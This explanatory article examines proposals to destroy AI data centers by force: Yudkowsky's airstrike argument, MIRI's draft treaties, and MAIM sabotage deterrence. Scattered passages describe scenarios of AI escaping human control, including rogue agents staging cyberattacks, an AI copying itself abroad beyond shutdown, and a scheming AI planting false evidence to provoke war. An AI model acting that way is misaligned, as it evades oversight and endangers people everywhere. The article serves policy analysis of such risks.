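# Physical destruction of data centers as a last-resort AI safeguard

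## What an AI data center is, and what a strike on one is meant to stop

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses networked computers for training and running artificial intelligence, along with their power and cooling equipment. Since 2023, some writers on AI risk have argued that governments should be ready to destroy such a site by force if nothing else will stop a dangerous project. This proposal raises the questions of whether destroying the hardware could serve as a safeguard if a project became intolerably dangerous and nobody would switch it off, and how much harm a strike would do to people in and around the site, to the services that run on it, and through any war that followed.

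### The hardware

The work happens on AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's GPUs that do the calculations behind AI models. Builders pack them into racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall, because chips that share a calculation have to exchange data quickly. Network switches join the racks to one another, so that many thousands of chips can work on a single job. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes and about ten times the draw of a typical rack in a data center without AI, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. (Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks the computing power behind AI.)

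Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so pumps push a liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outside the building. Electricity comes from the public grid, on-site power plants, or both, usually with diesel generators as backup.

Analysts measure a site by its electrical power. Epoch AI counts this in nested layers: the GPUs, the servers that hold them, all the computing equipment including network switches ("IT power"), and the whole facility with its cooling, lighting and losses. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site by IT power in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. Next were Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, at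 about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. If a site the size of Abilene held only the Nvidia racks described above, it would have room for at most about 8,000 of them, or nearly 600,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimated these numbers from satellite images, permits and company statements, and reckons that about four in five of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The numbers will also date quickly. For example, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI puts the combined IT power of 99 AI data centers at 15.7 gigawatts. The largest site currently accounts for only about a fifteenth of that, and its share of all AI data center power is even smaller because the count leaves out many smaller sites.

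Abilene will cost about $32 billion in construction and computing equipment and take around two years to build. Construction can go faster. xAI reportedly finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Build times matter because an owner can replace a destroyed site, so a large part of a strike's benefit is the delay it causes.

### Training a model and running one

A training run is the long computation, on many chips at once, that produces an AI model. It gradually adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, which means loading the weights onto the chips and giving the model questions or tasks.

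Training is the part that needs a giant site. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion operations, which would take a 2024 iPad Pro about 400,000 years, and used the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The computation used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is that companies will keep doing each training run mostly at one site for the next couple of years, because single sites are growing fast enough to allow it, but it calls this far from certain.

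Running a model is much less tied to one place than training it. One copy needs only a small fraction of the chips that trained it, and its users can be far away. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to get from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand words, so the distance adds little to the wait.

A model's weights are stored as a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes and fit on a single commercial disk drive. A strike during a training run therefore interrupts the computation, but it destroys the half-trained model only if no backup exists elsewhere. A strike after training destroys chips, but the model survives if anyone has a copy elsewhere.

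Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that the term "data center" covers both facilities for everyday cloud services, such as email and payments, and facilities purpose-built for AI, and that some sites do both jobs. Even a site used only for AI may serve several customers at once. Outsiders can usually see from the cooling equipment that a building is a data center, but they often cannot tell who is using the chips or for what. A government that wants to stop one particular project has to find that out by other means.

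### Three purposes

People who discuss strikes on data centers have at least three different dangers in mind, which are easy to confuse.

The oldest proposal is to use strikes to enforce a ban. When the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for airstrikes on rogue data centers, he meant facilities that break an international limit on AI. Suppose most of the world's governments agree to cap the size of AI sites, and a state outside the agreement starts to build a gigawatt campus. The members would have plenty of warning, because construction would take many months and the chillers would be visible in satellite images. They could protest, bargain and impose penalties before the site started running. If they did strike, they would be acting as a coalition against a rule-breaker, and their aim would be to preserve the limit. Destroying the campus would achieve little if it drove other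 states to build smaller sites in secret.

A second group of writers is concerned with rivalry between great powers. Their best-known idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. For example, one nuclear-armed state might learn from its spies that another has begun a training run that both expect to yield a decisive military advantage. Nobody has broken an agreed rule, and the state considering a strike would be attacking one that can strike back. It may have only weeks of warning, which has to come from intelligence on what the chips are doing, because the building looks the same from above before and after the run starts. The attacker only needs to keep the rival from gaining the advantage first, not to rid the world of the technology, so a year's delay might be enough. Ideally, the threat would deter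 the rival and nobody would carry it out.

The remaining purpose is to halt an AI that humans no longer control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. In an exercise reported in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack, since the international response depended on it.

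That example differs from the other two in nearly every respect. There may be only hours of warning, or none before the damage begins. The hardware may be in the government's own country or an ally's, and may belong to a company that is itself a victim. A partly successful strike achieves little, because any copy of the AI still running elsewhere can carry on. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem, and they found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

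*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that a rogue AI has already spread around the world and examines three responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools to fight the rogue one. Bombing a data center is understandably not among them, since destroying one building would not stop an AI that has spread that far. A strike on one site suits a narrower case, in which the AI is still confined to a known place but nobody there can or will turn it off. That case is possible, but it may not last long.

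Evidence about strikes with one purpose therefore does not necessarily apply to strikes with another. For example, how quickly the owner can rebuild matters a lot to a rival that wants a year's delay, but it hardly matters to people facing an AI that has copied itself abroad.

### Why it comes last

Those who propose a strike call it a last resort because a government has many milder ways to stop a computation. The mildest is to have the owner stop it, which takes only some commands. If the owner refuses, a state with authority over the site can order a shutdown, go to court or have the electricity cut off. Cutting the grid connection might not be enough, because plans for one Anthropic site include 238 diesel emergency generators, and some campuses make their own power from gas. But officials who control the premises can shut down the generators too.

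In *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) drafted a clause that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system it hosts. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks that posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. If they broke these rules, officials could close the premises and turn the systems off themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation. The minister would have to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days.

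Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record of the debate, lists the clause among those before the House of Commons on June 16, 2026. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords as a "vital safety net". The government opposed the idea, so it is unlikely to become law. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), a government spokesperson told the BBC that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", since blocking models at home would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly objected that Britain's switch would do nothing about superintelligent systems built in the United States.

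This is a weak argument against having the power at all, because a country with dangerous hardware on its territory would still want a lawful way to turn it off. But the objection does point to the hard case, a data center outside the state's jurisdiction. The state can't rely on orders, courts or power cuts there, and the proposals for airstrikes are mostly about data centers of this kind.

Even abroad, governments have options short of a physical attack. They can negotiate, impose sanctions or withhold chips. Export restrictions seem to have had an effect on Russia. A Kremlin-aligned university estimates that the country trails the United States and China in AI by as much as three to five years, which Martin attributes to both a lack of advanced chips and the departure of engineers. The next step is sabotage by cyberattack, which can disrupt a project without destroying buildings or killing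 the people in them. The last is a kinetic attack, which uses physical force, such as a missile or drone strike. Sanctions take months or years to work, however, so a government might have to skip them if an AI were already out of control.

### Preventive and pre-emptive

Strategists and lawyers usually classify first strikes by timing. A pre-emptive strike is meant to stop an attack the striker believes is imminent, as when enemy aircraft are fueling on the runway. A preventive strike is aimed at a danger that may arise later, such as a weapon a rival is still building. Governments find preventive strikes much harder to justify, because they rest on a forecast and other remedies still have more time to work.

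By this definition, bombing a half-built campus to enforce a ban is preventive. Bombing a rival's training run is also preventive, unless the rival would use the finished model immediately in an attack, which would make the strike preemptive. Neither term fits well when the strike is meant to halt an AI that is already doing harm, because both were developed to describe states that decide to attack one another, and an AI accident may involve no such decision.

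The philosopher Ezekiel Vergara's *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* argues that pre-emption differs from prevention in how certain the unjustified harm is, not in how soon it will occur. If that is right, a strike on a distant danger could count as pre-emptive, provided the harm was certain. Someone convinced that a given training run will end in catastrophe could use this argument to call a strike pre-emptive, but the two sides dispute whether the catastrophe is certain.

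No state is known to have struck a data center to prevent an AI catastrophe, so all the evidence on whether such a strike would work is by analogy. Engineers and satellite analysts can describe the sites and estimate how long they take to replace. Other evidence comes from past preventive strikes on nuclear programs, studies of how conflicts escalate, and international law on when states may use force. Data centers were attacked in the wars of 2026, but for other reasons. Council on Foreign Relations fellow Martin writes that Ukraine hit three sites of the Russian internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian sites.

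## Airstrikes as enforcement of a ban on advanced AI

The proposal to enforce a ban on AI with airstrikes dates from a TIME article published on March 29, 2023, by Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. On the same day, an open letter called for AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. Yudkowsky thought the pause would be better than nothing, but he refused to sign the letter because he considered it far too little.

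### The argument of 2023

His case starts from the prediction that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people using anything like present methods, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. Developers don't know how to make an AI care about people, and a superhuman AI that didn't care about them would use the world's resources for other purposes, even without malice.

He wanted the halt to be indefinite because he expected that making superhuman AI safe would take decades. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought the safety work could easily take half as long. He also thought researchers couldn't learn from a failure with superhuman AI, as engineers normally do, because nobody would survive it.

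The halt would also have to be worldwide, since an AI built in one country could kill people in all the others. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters and stop all large training runs, including those of their own armed forces. They would track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. Yudkowsky considered only one exception, for AI trained purely on biology, and he was ready to drop it if it complicated the plan.

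The last measure on this list is force. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His proposal assumes that an agreement exists, its members have closed their own large clusters, and an outsider is building one anyway. He was not proposing that anyone bomb the data centers running in 2023.

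He gave no minimum size for the cluster, did not mention warnings or sanctions, and did not specify how good the intelligence had to be. The last omission is serious. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist, and a hostile state, or a scheming AI that would gain from a war between humans, could plant evidence of a nonexistent cluster.

Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan. In a note he added two days later, he called it a horrible last resort and wrote that he expected everyone to die.

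### The risk of nuclear war

The most controversial passage concerned nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said he wanted the world to threaten to "nuke countries" that would not stop.

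That is a misreading. In his March 31 note, Yudkowsky explained that the strike would use conventional weapons and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He was referring to the risk that the country under attack would retaliate with nuclear weapons. But VICE also made an objection that applies even to a conventional strike, which is that if either the United States or China bombed a data center in the other country, it would start a war between nuclear powers.

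Whether that risk is worth running depends heavily on how likely the AI catastrophe is. Suppose a strike carries a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. Its expected toll is then 5% of everyone alive. Even if the strike were certain to stop the project, it would save lives on average only if the project had a more than 5% chance of killing everyone. If the strike had only an even chance of stopping it, the project would have to be twice as dangerous. (People who give weight to future generations would accept a strike at lower odds, because humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war and can't recover from extinction.)

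Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the obvious outcome of building advanced AI, so for him the risk of extinction easily outweighs the risks of an airstrike. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. At 10%, the comparison is much closer, because that figure covers every AI project in the world and a single rogue site would account for only part of it.

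Yudkowsky answers that a clear enough threat would make the strike unnecessary. He blames both world wars partly on governments that failed to say in advance what they would fight over. In 2023 he imagined a GPU farm that Russia had sworn to defend with nuclear weapons. If Britain, the United States and China believed the site could kill their populations, he argued, they would destroy it despite that threat, so it would be much safer for Russia to know this beforehand. He added that they should be just as explicit even if their fear of AI was mistaken, since Russia would face the same attack either way.

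Even a clear threat can fail. A nuclear-armed government might suspect a bluff, or fear that giving in once would invite further ultimatums. It might respond by hiding its chips and speeding up its work, which would raise the risk of war without reducing the risk from AI.

In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky uses North Korea as his example instead. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he would have diplomats tell it sincerely that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that they would destroy the site unless North Korea shut it down. This adds the warning that was missing in 2023. North Korea has around 50 nuclear bombs, but he doubts it would use them, because that would end badly for North Korea. His reasoning is plausible for a small state facing both great powers at once, but less reassuring about Russia, whose arsenal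 could destroy any of the countries threatening it.

### States that never signed

Arms-control agreements normally bind only the states that join them. Yudkowsky conceded this in 2023 and called an alliance that threatens to strike non-members extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. He believes that without the strike, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The strike is a precedent for bombing a foreign facility to stop a weapons program, but a poor one for a coalition that enforces its rules on non-members, because Israel acted alone and under no treaty.

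Yudkowsky would apply the ban even to countries that have not agreed to it, because he thinks the danger would not stay within their borders. In the 2026 essay, he argues that a product that endangers only willing customers is mostly their own business, while one that harms people nearby, as cigarettes do, is a matter for a city or a country. Superintelligence, he says, would kill people on the other side of the planet, so a data center in Iceland would threaten Americans as much as one in Texas. If the ban needed every country's consent, any one country could block it.

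This is a good argument that outsiders have a stake in what happens inside a foreign data center, but it does not establish what they may do about it. A poor country might build a cluster to search for a cure for a disease that is killing its people. Foreign governments could then threaten to bomb the site, even though the country never agreed to the cap and does not believe the prediction behind it.

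Scher and her or his co-authors, all of them at MIRI, have a partial answer.

The draft treaty would let member countries keep using AI chips under supervision, and it would not ban narrow medical AI. A poor country could therefore join and run a medical AI project with inspectors present. This makes the demand on that country lighter, but the threat of airstrikes would still back it.

### State force and private violence

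Other critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence in general. He replied on March 30, 2023, that every law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. He wrote that an effective treaty may likewise mean sanctions that starve families, or a war, and that he had mentioned airstrikes so that readers could judge whether the treaty was worth those consequences.

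The dispute resumed in 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Yudkowsky condemned the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* and explained at length how it differs from what he wants. He argued that lawful force, at its best, is predictable and avoidable, unlike a firebombing by a stranger. It comes from a few known sources whose rules anyone can learn, so people who pay their taxes can count on the police to leave them alone.

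He also argues that private violence would not work, even for someone with no moral scruples. If one AI company collapsed, its competitors would buy its unused chips. If the researcher about to make the next advance died, someone else would make a different one a few months later. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, just slightly later. Attacks also reduce public sympathy for the movement.

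Some commenters on the essay questioned its distinction between force used by states and force used by anyone else. One pointed out that the English Parliament took up arms against Charles I to defend rules the king was breaking, and that states often use force capriciously. Another argued that violence looks less effective than it is because violent movements that win write the history. These are fair objections to a general theory of political violence, but they barely weaken the practical argument about AI, because an attack on one person or building leaves the rest of the industry running.

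The same argument applies to states. A government that bombed one foreign data center while all the others kept running would gain little more than an arsonist would. Yudkowsky accepts this and describes the airstrike as a way to protect a ban that is already working. He therefore objects when opponents summarize his view as "bombing datacenters", a phrase he says he never used and that brings to mind a man with a truck bomb.

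Some opponents go further and say that warnings of extinction will eventually drive someone to violence, whatever the speakers intend. Yudkowsky agrees that the movement's leaders must urge their followers to stay peaceful. But he thinks it would be foolish to restrict what everyone else may discuss because one disturbed person might react violently.

### From the book to a draft treaty

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, they want an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best 2024 chips, a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI, and treaties backed by a threat to bomb data centers. The reviewer found these remedies draconian but understandable given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled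 Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats the book's central argument as unproven.

MIRI has since turned the idea into legal text, in two versions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book and gives power to a council of 15 states. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a version in which the United States and China would lead and other countries would join later. The two versions have nearly identical passages on the use of force.

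The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 operations without permission. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10^24, or a trillion trillion, would be illegal. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times this limit, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times. People could still use existing models, but training one further with more than 10^23 operations would be illegal.

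To support the limit on training, any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform about 16,000 trillion operations per second, so running at full speed they would need two years to reach the legal maximum of 10^24 operations. Anyone who stayed below the hardware limit would therefore be too slow to break the training limit on a large scale.

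That protection would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After five years, a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^21, which is below the monitoring threshold and which the 16 chips could complete in about three days. The proposal would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. If those restrictions failed, airstrikes would also become much less useful, because the coalition would have to look for single rooms instead of gigawatt campuses.

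To check compliance, governments would first have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, intelligence, electricity consumption and tips from whistleblowers, who could claim asylum. Inspectors would then work inside the monitored facilities. They could also have the owners connect the chips with cables that are fast enough for running a model but too slow for training one. If a member came under suspicion, the council could order an inspection, and the member would have 24 hours to open the site. The United States and China would keep spying on each other, and each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites.

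### What comes before a strike

A dispute between members would begin with a written question. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the council then found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

Article XII allows a member to act when there is credible evidence that any state or group, whether or not it has joined the treaty, is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and normally trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first. The member must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will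 stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a regime. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

This plan is far more careful than one sentence in a magazine, but some of its safeguards are weaker than they look. A member can strike without the council's permission, because the council reviews the action only afterwards. In the version led by the United States and China, the council decides by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. In the version with a 15-member council, a majority could decide.

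Every member also has the power to strike. Yudkowsky praises lawful force for coming from a short list of known sources, but if most of the world joined, well over a hundred governments would have the right to judge the evidence and attack. Letting only the council authorize strikes would fit his standard better, though it would be slower.

The drafters let members skip the milder steps in an emergency. They also chose to keep AI chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they admit that a country that broke the rules might build superintelligence quickly as a result. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, the same country might need a decade or more. Keeping the chips therefore makes it more likely that a crisis would leave no time for sanctions.

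The trigger is also low. In the version MIRI published with the book, the law would presume that any unauthorized training run above the limits was aimed at superintelligence. A run half the size of DeepSeek-R1's would qualify. The proportionality requirement would presumably rule out bombing a country over such a run, but the text doesn't specify how dangerous a project must be for an airstrike to be proportionate.

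Members would also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate for it. A country that never joined would have made no such promise, and it is the most likely target. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it would still be open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

### Whether the threat belongs in the treaty

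Supporters of the clause argue that compliance with a ban would be voluntary unless the ban were backed by force. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The drafters think the world could not survive even one superintelligence, though it has survived a nuclear-armed North Korea. They also want the threat of force to deter leaders who wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them and so have no other reason to hold back.

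Critics can reply that most arms-control treaties work without any such clause. Countries comply because they want others to comply, or because they fear sanctions and isolation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modeled much of their procedure, refers grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council and does not authorize individual members to bomb a factory. Countries frightened enough to ban advanced AI would also have powerful peaceful ways to put pressure on a holdout, starting with restricting its supply of chips.

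The drafters acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the use of force implicit. Their precedents are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes use force against weapons programs, but no clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the attackers that right, so the cases do not show that a treaty should authorize force in advance. Whether a new treaty could lawfully do so, especially against non-members, is a separate question.

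Scher and colleagues write the threat down because it deters better if everyone understands it, and because a written rule can limit the attacker. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that states which grasp the danger may attack each other's AI projects with or without a treaty, and that inspections and a procedure for disputes would give them alternatives. These are reasonable arguments for stating the limits on force openly, but weaker ones for letting each member decide alone when to use it, since the deterrent would work just as well if the council had to approve.

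Other measures could reduce the reliance on missiles. Scher and colleagues mention switches inside the chip clusters that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's hardware. New chips could instead need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or members could put their main clusters in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty. The drafters left these measures out to keep the demands on members small. All of them would work only on hardware the coalition already controlled, so they could not stop a secret cluster of untracked chips.

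No government has adopted either draft, and MIRI does not expect one to do so soon. Its staff describe themselves as "not policy experts" and intend the text for a world whose leaders already take the danger seriously. They propose starting much smaller, with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs. Binding limits would come later. Both countries would have to take part, because Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if only the United States halted. Even if both halted, a third country might catch up in a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere.

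## Sabotage as deterrence between rival states

MIRI's draft treaties work only if the great powers agree to a ban. MAIM, a standoff in which rival states deter each other by threatening sabotage, would not require such an agreement. The paper *Superintelligence Strategy* described MAIM in March 2025 and named it after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI. The evidence for and against MAIM consists of strategic theory and analogies with nuclear weapons, so the case for it depends on whether its premises hold.

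### Why states would threaten sabotage

The argument starts with a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it may be able to invent weapons faster than anyone can respond to them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons as examples, and think the rival might even be able to destroy a nuclear-armed enemy without retaliation. If the rival loses control, the AI endangers everyone, including the rival's own allies. Either outcome gives the government reason to fear for its country's survival, so it doesn't have to work out which is more likely before it acts.

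Experts disagree about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. FAI's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that it can. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the opposing case that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal at once would probably miss some of it, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads to launch in reply. But MAIM only requires governments to believe in the danger. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that fear of American dominance through AI could provoke a preventive attack even if such dominance were technically impossible.

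The other main premise is that sabotage is easy. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the giant sites used by leading AI projects are hard to put underground, that most AI companies have lax security, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but the effort would slow it down in the race.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a state close to building superintelligence should expect sabotage, and that a state expecting sabotage has much less reason to try to build it. In the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they ask readers to imagine that China has overtaken the American labs and is close to AI that improves itself, a situation in which few people in Washington would want to wait.

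They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without humans and each generation designs a better one. This matters because the leading countries are otherwise close in AI ability. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney noted in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, which makes lasting dominance look hard to achieve. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous gap in ability. Humans would also be supervising the research less closely than ever, so seeking dominance this way carries a high risk of losing control.

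Delaney separates the paper's prediction that states will sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence from its recommendation that they strengthen this standoff because it is the safest path available. Readers often conflate the two. Someone could accept the prediction and reject the recommendation, or think mutual sabotage would be a good arrangement that governments will never dare to set up.

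### The escalation ladder

The paper arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. States start by spying to learn what a rival's project is doing. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run, and the developers may never learn why their model turned out badly. Stuxnet is the usual comparison. If that fails, the attacker can disrupt the project with overt cyberattacks. Above these are kinetic attacks on data centers. The paper says some leaders may contemplate them, but calls them "likely unnecessary". At the top are broader hostilities, which threaten things unrelated to AI.

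In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, writes that escalating gradually gives the rival repeated chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one. Delaney adds that it can prove the attacker is serious. His own escalation ladder is grimmer and includes, in ascending order, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear weapons, though he thinks each step is much less likely than the one below.

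Kinetic attacks are unnecessary only while milder measures such as hacking and covert sabotage work, and these may stop working. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether a state can keep sabotaging the same rival, since each attack uses up a method and shows the victim what to repair. After a few attacks, there might be no covert methods left. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) support deterrence as an alternative to a race, but they warn that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

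Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity at AI companies, so that foreign governments can see in and can disrupt a project without bombing it. Barnett and Scher describe the target as security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in the intelligence services of rival states. That range is narrow, and it would be hard for a company to explain to its investors why it was aiming for it. Weak security also makes models easier to steal. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article pointed out that theft could itself count as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the rivals. But theft also gives a second country the dangerous model, which doesn't help if the fear is that the AI will escape control.

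### Making the standoff safer

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't think a standoff that arises by itself would be safe. They want governments to discuss which projects would provoke an attack and what form it would take, so that nobody crosses a red line by accident. They also want companies to build data centers far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. Inspections, perhaps aided by AI, would distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that runs ordinary consumer services. The rivals could also set up a joint off-switch, which would let them halt a project without attacking it.

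These measures vary a lot in how much trust they require. A government can announce a red line or choose a remote site on its own, but inspections and a shared switch need the rival's consent. According to the paper, the threat of sabotage will produce that consent, because a state would rather open its data centers to inspectors than have them sabotaged.

Abecassis thinks this reasoning is circular. A state that threatens to attack when a rival crosses a red line must be able to detect the crossing. If it can only do that through inspections, it needs inspectors in place before it can make the threat that is supposed to get them in. The one way out he sees is to threaten targets the state can already see, such as data centers with no clear link to dangerous work or targets outside AI, but the rival would reasonably call that blackmail.

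The problem may be less circular than he suggests. Spies and satellites already reveal something about AI projects, and a government could use even this limited information to bargain for a first, limited inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine this kind of gradual shift from espionage and sabotage to verification. They say the minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Barnett and Scher note that a version with enough monitoring, and with fewer chips available for a secret sprint, would resemble the international off-switch that MIRI wants. The two camps therefore disagree less about the goal than about whether threats can achieve it.

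### Retaliation and prevention

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. Each side keeps enough missiles safe, on submarines for example, to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither can gain by attacking first. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to attack before its rival can use superintelligence, because afterward the state may be unable to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a formal model of the AI race from 2025, likewise assumes that the loser has no credible second strike.

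The political scientist Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks this difference is fatal. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War standoff. That standoff was stable because a first strike was useless, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a policy.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that AI lacks most of them. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, can be seen coming, and is easy to trace to a country. The victim's ability to hit back survives, the counterattack almost certainly succeeds, and missiles do not launch themselves. Both sides understand all of this. An AI project, by contrast, may advance in small steps and out of sight, and an attack on it might fail or leave the victim unsure who was responsible.

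Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with MAD was only a teaching aid. They say MAIM resembles the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program more than it does the Cold War, and that it doesn't have to last for generations, only for the years it takes states to build something more verifiable. Since MAIM does not rely on retaliation, they argue, it needs neither a force that can survive a first strike nor proof of who committed the sabotage. A developer who expects a training run to fail has less reason to start it, whoever causes the failure.

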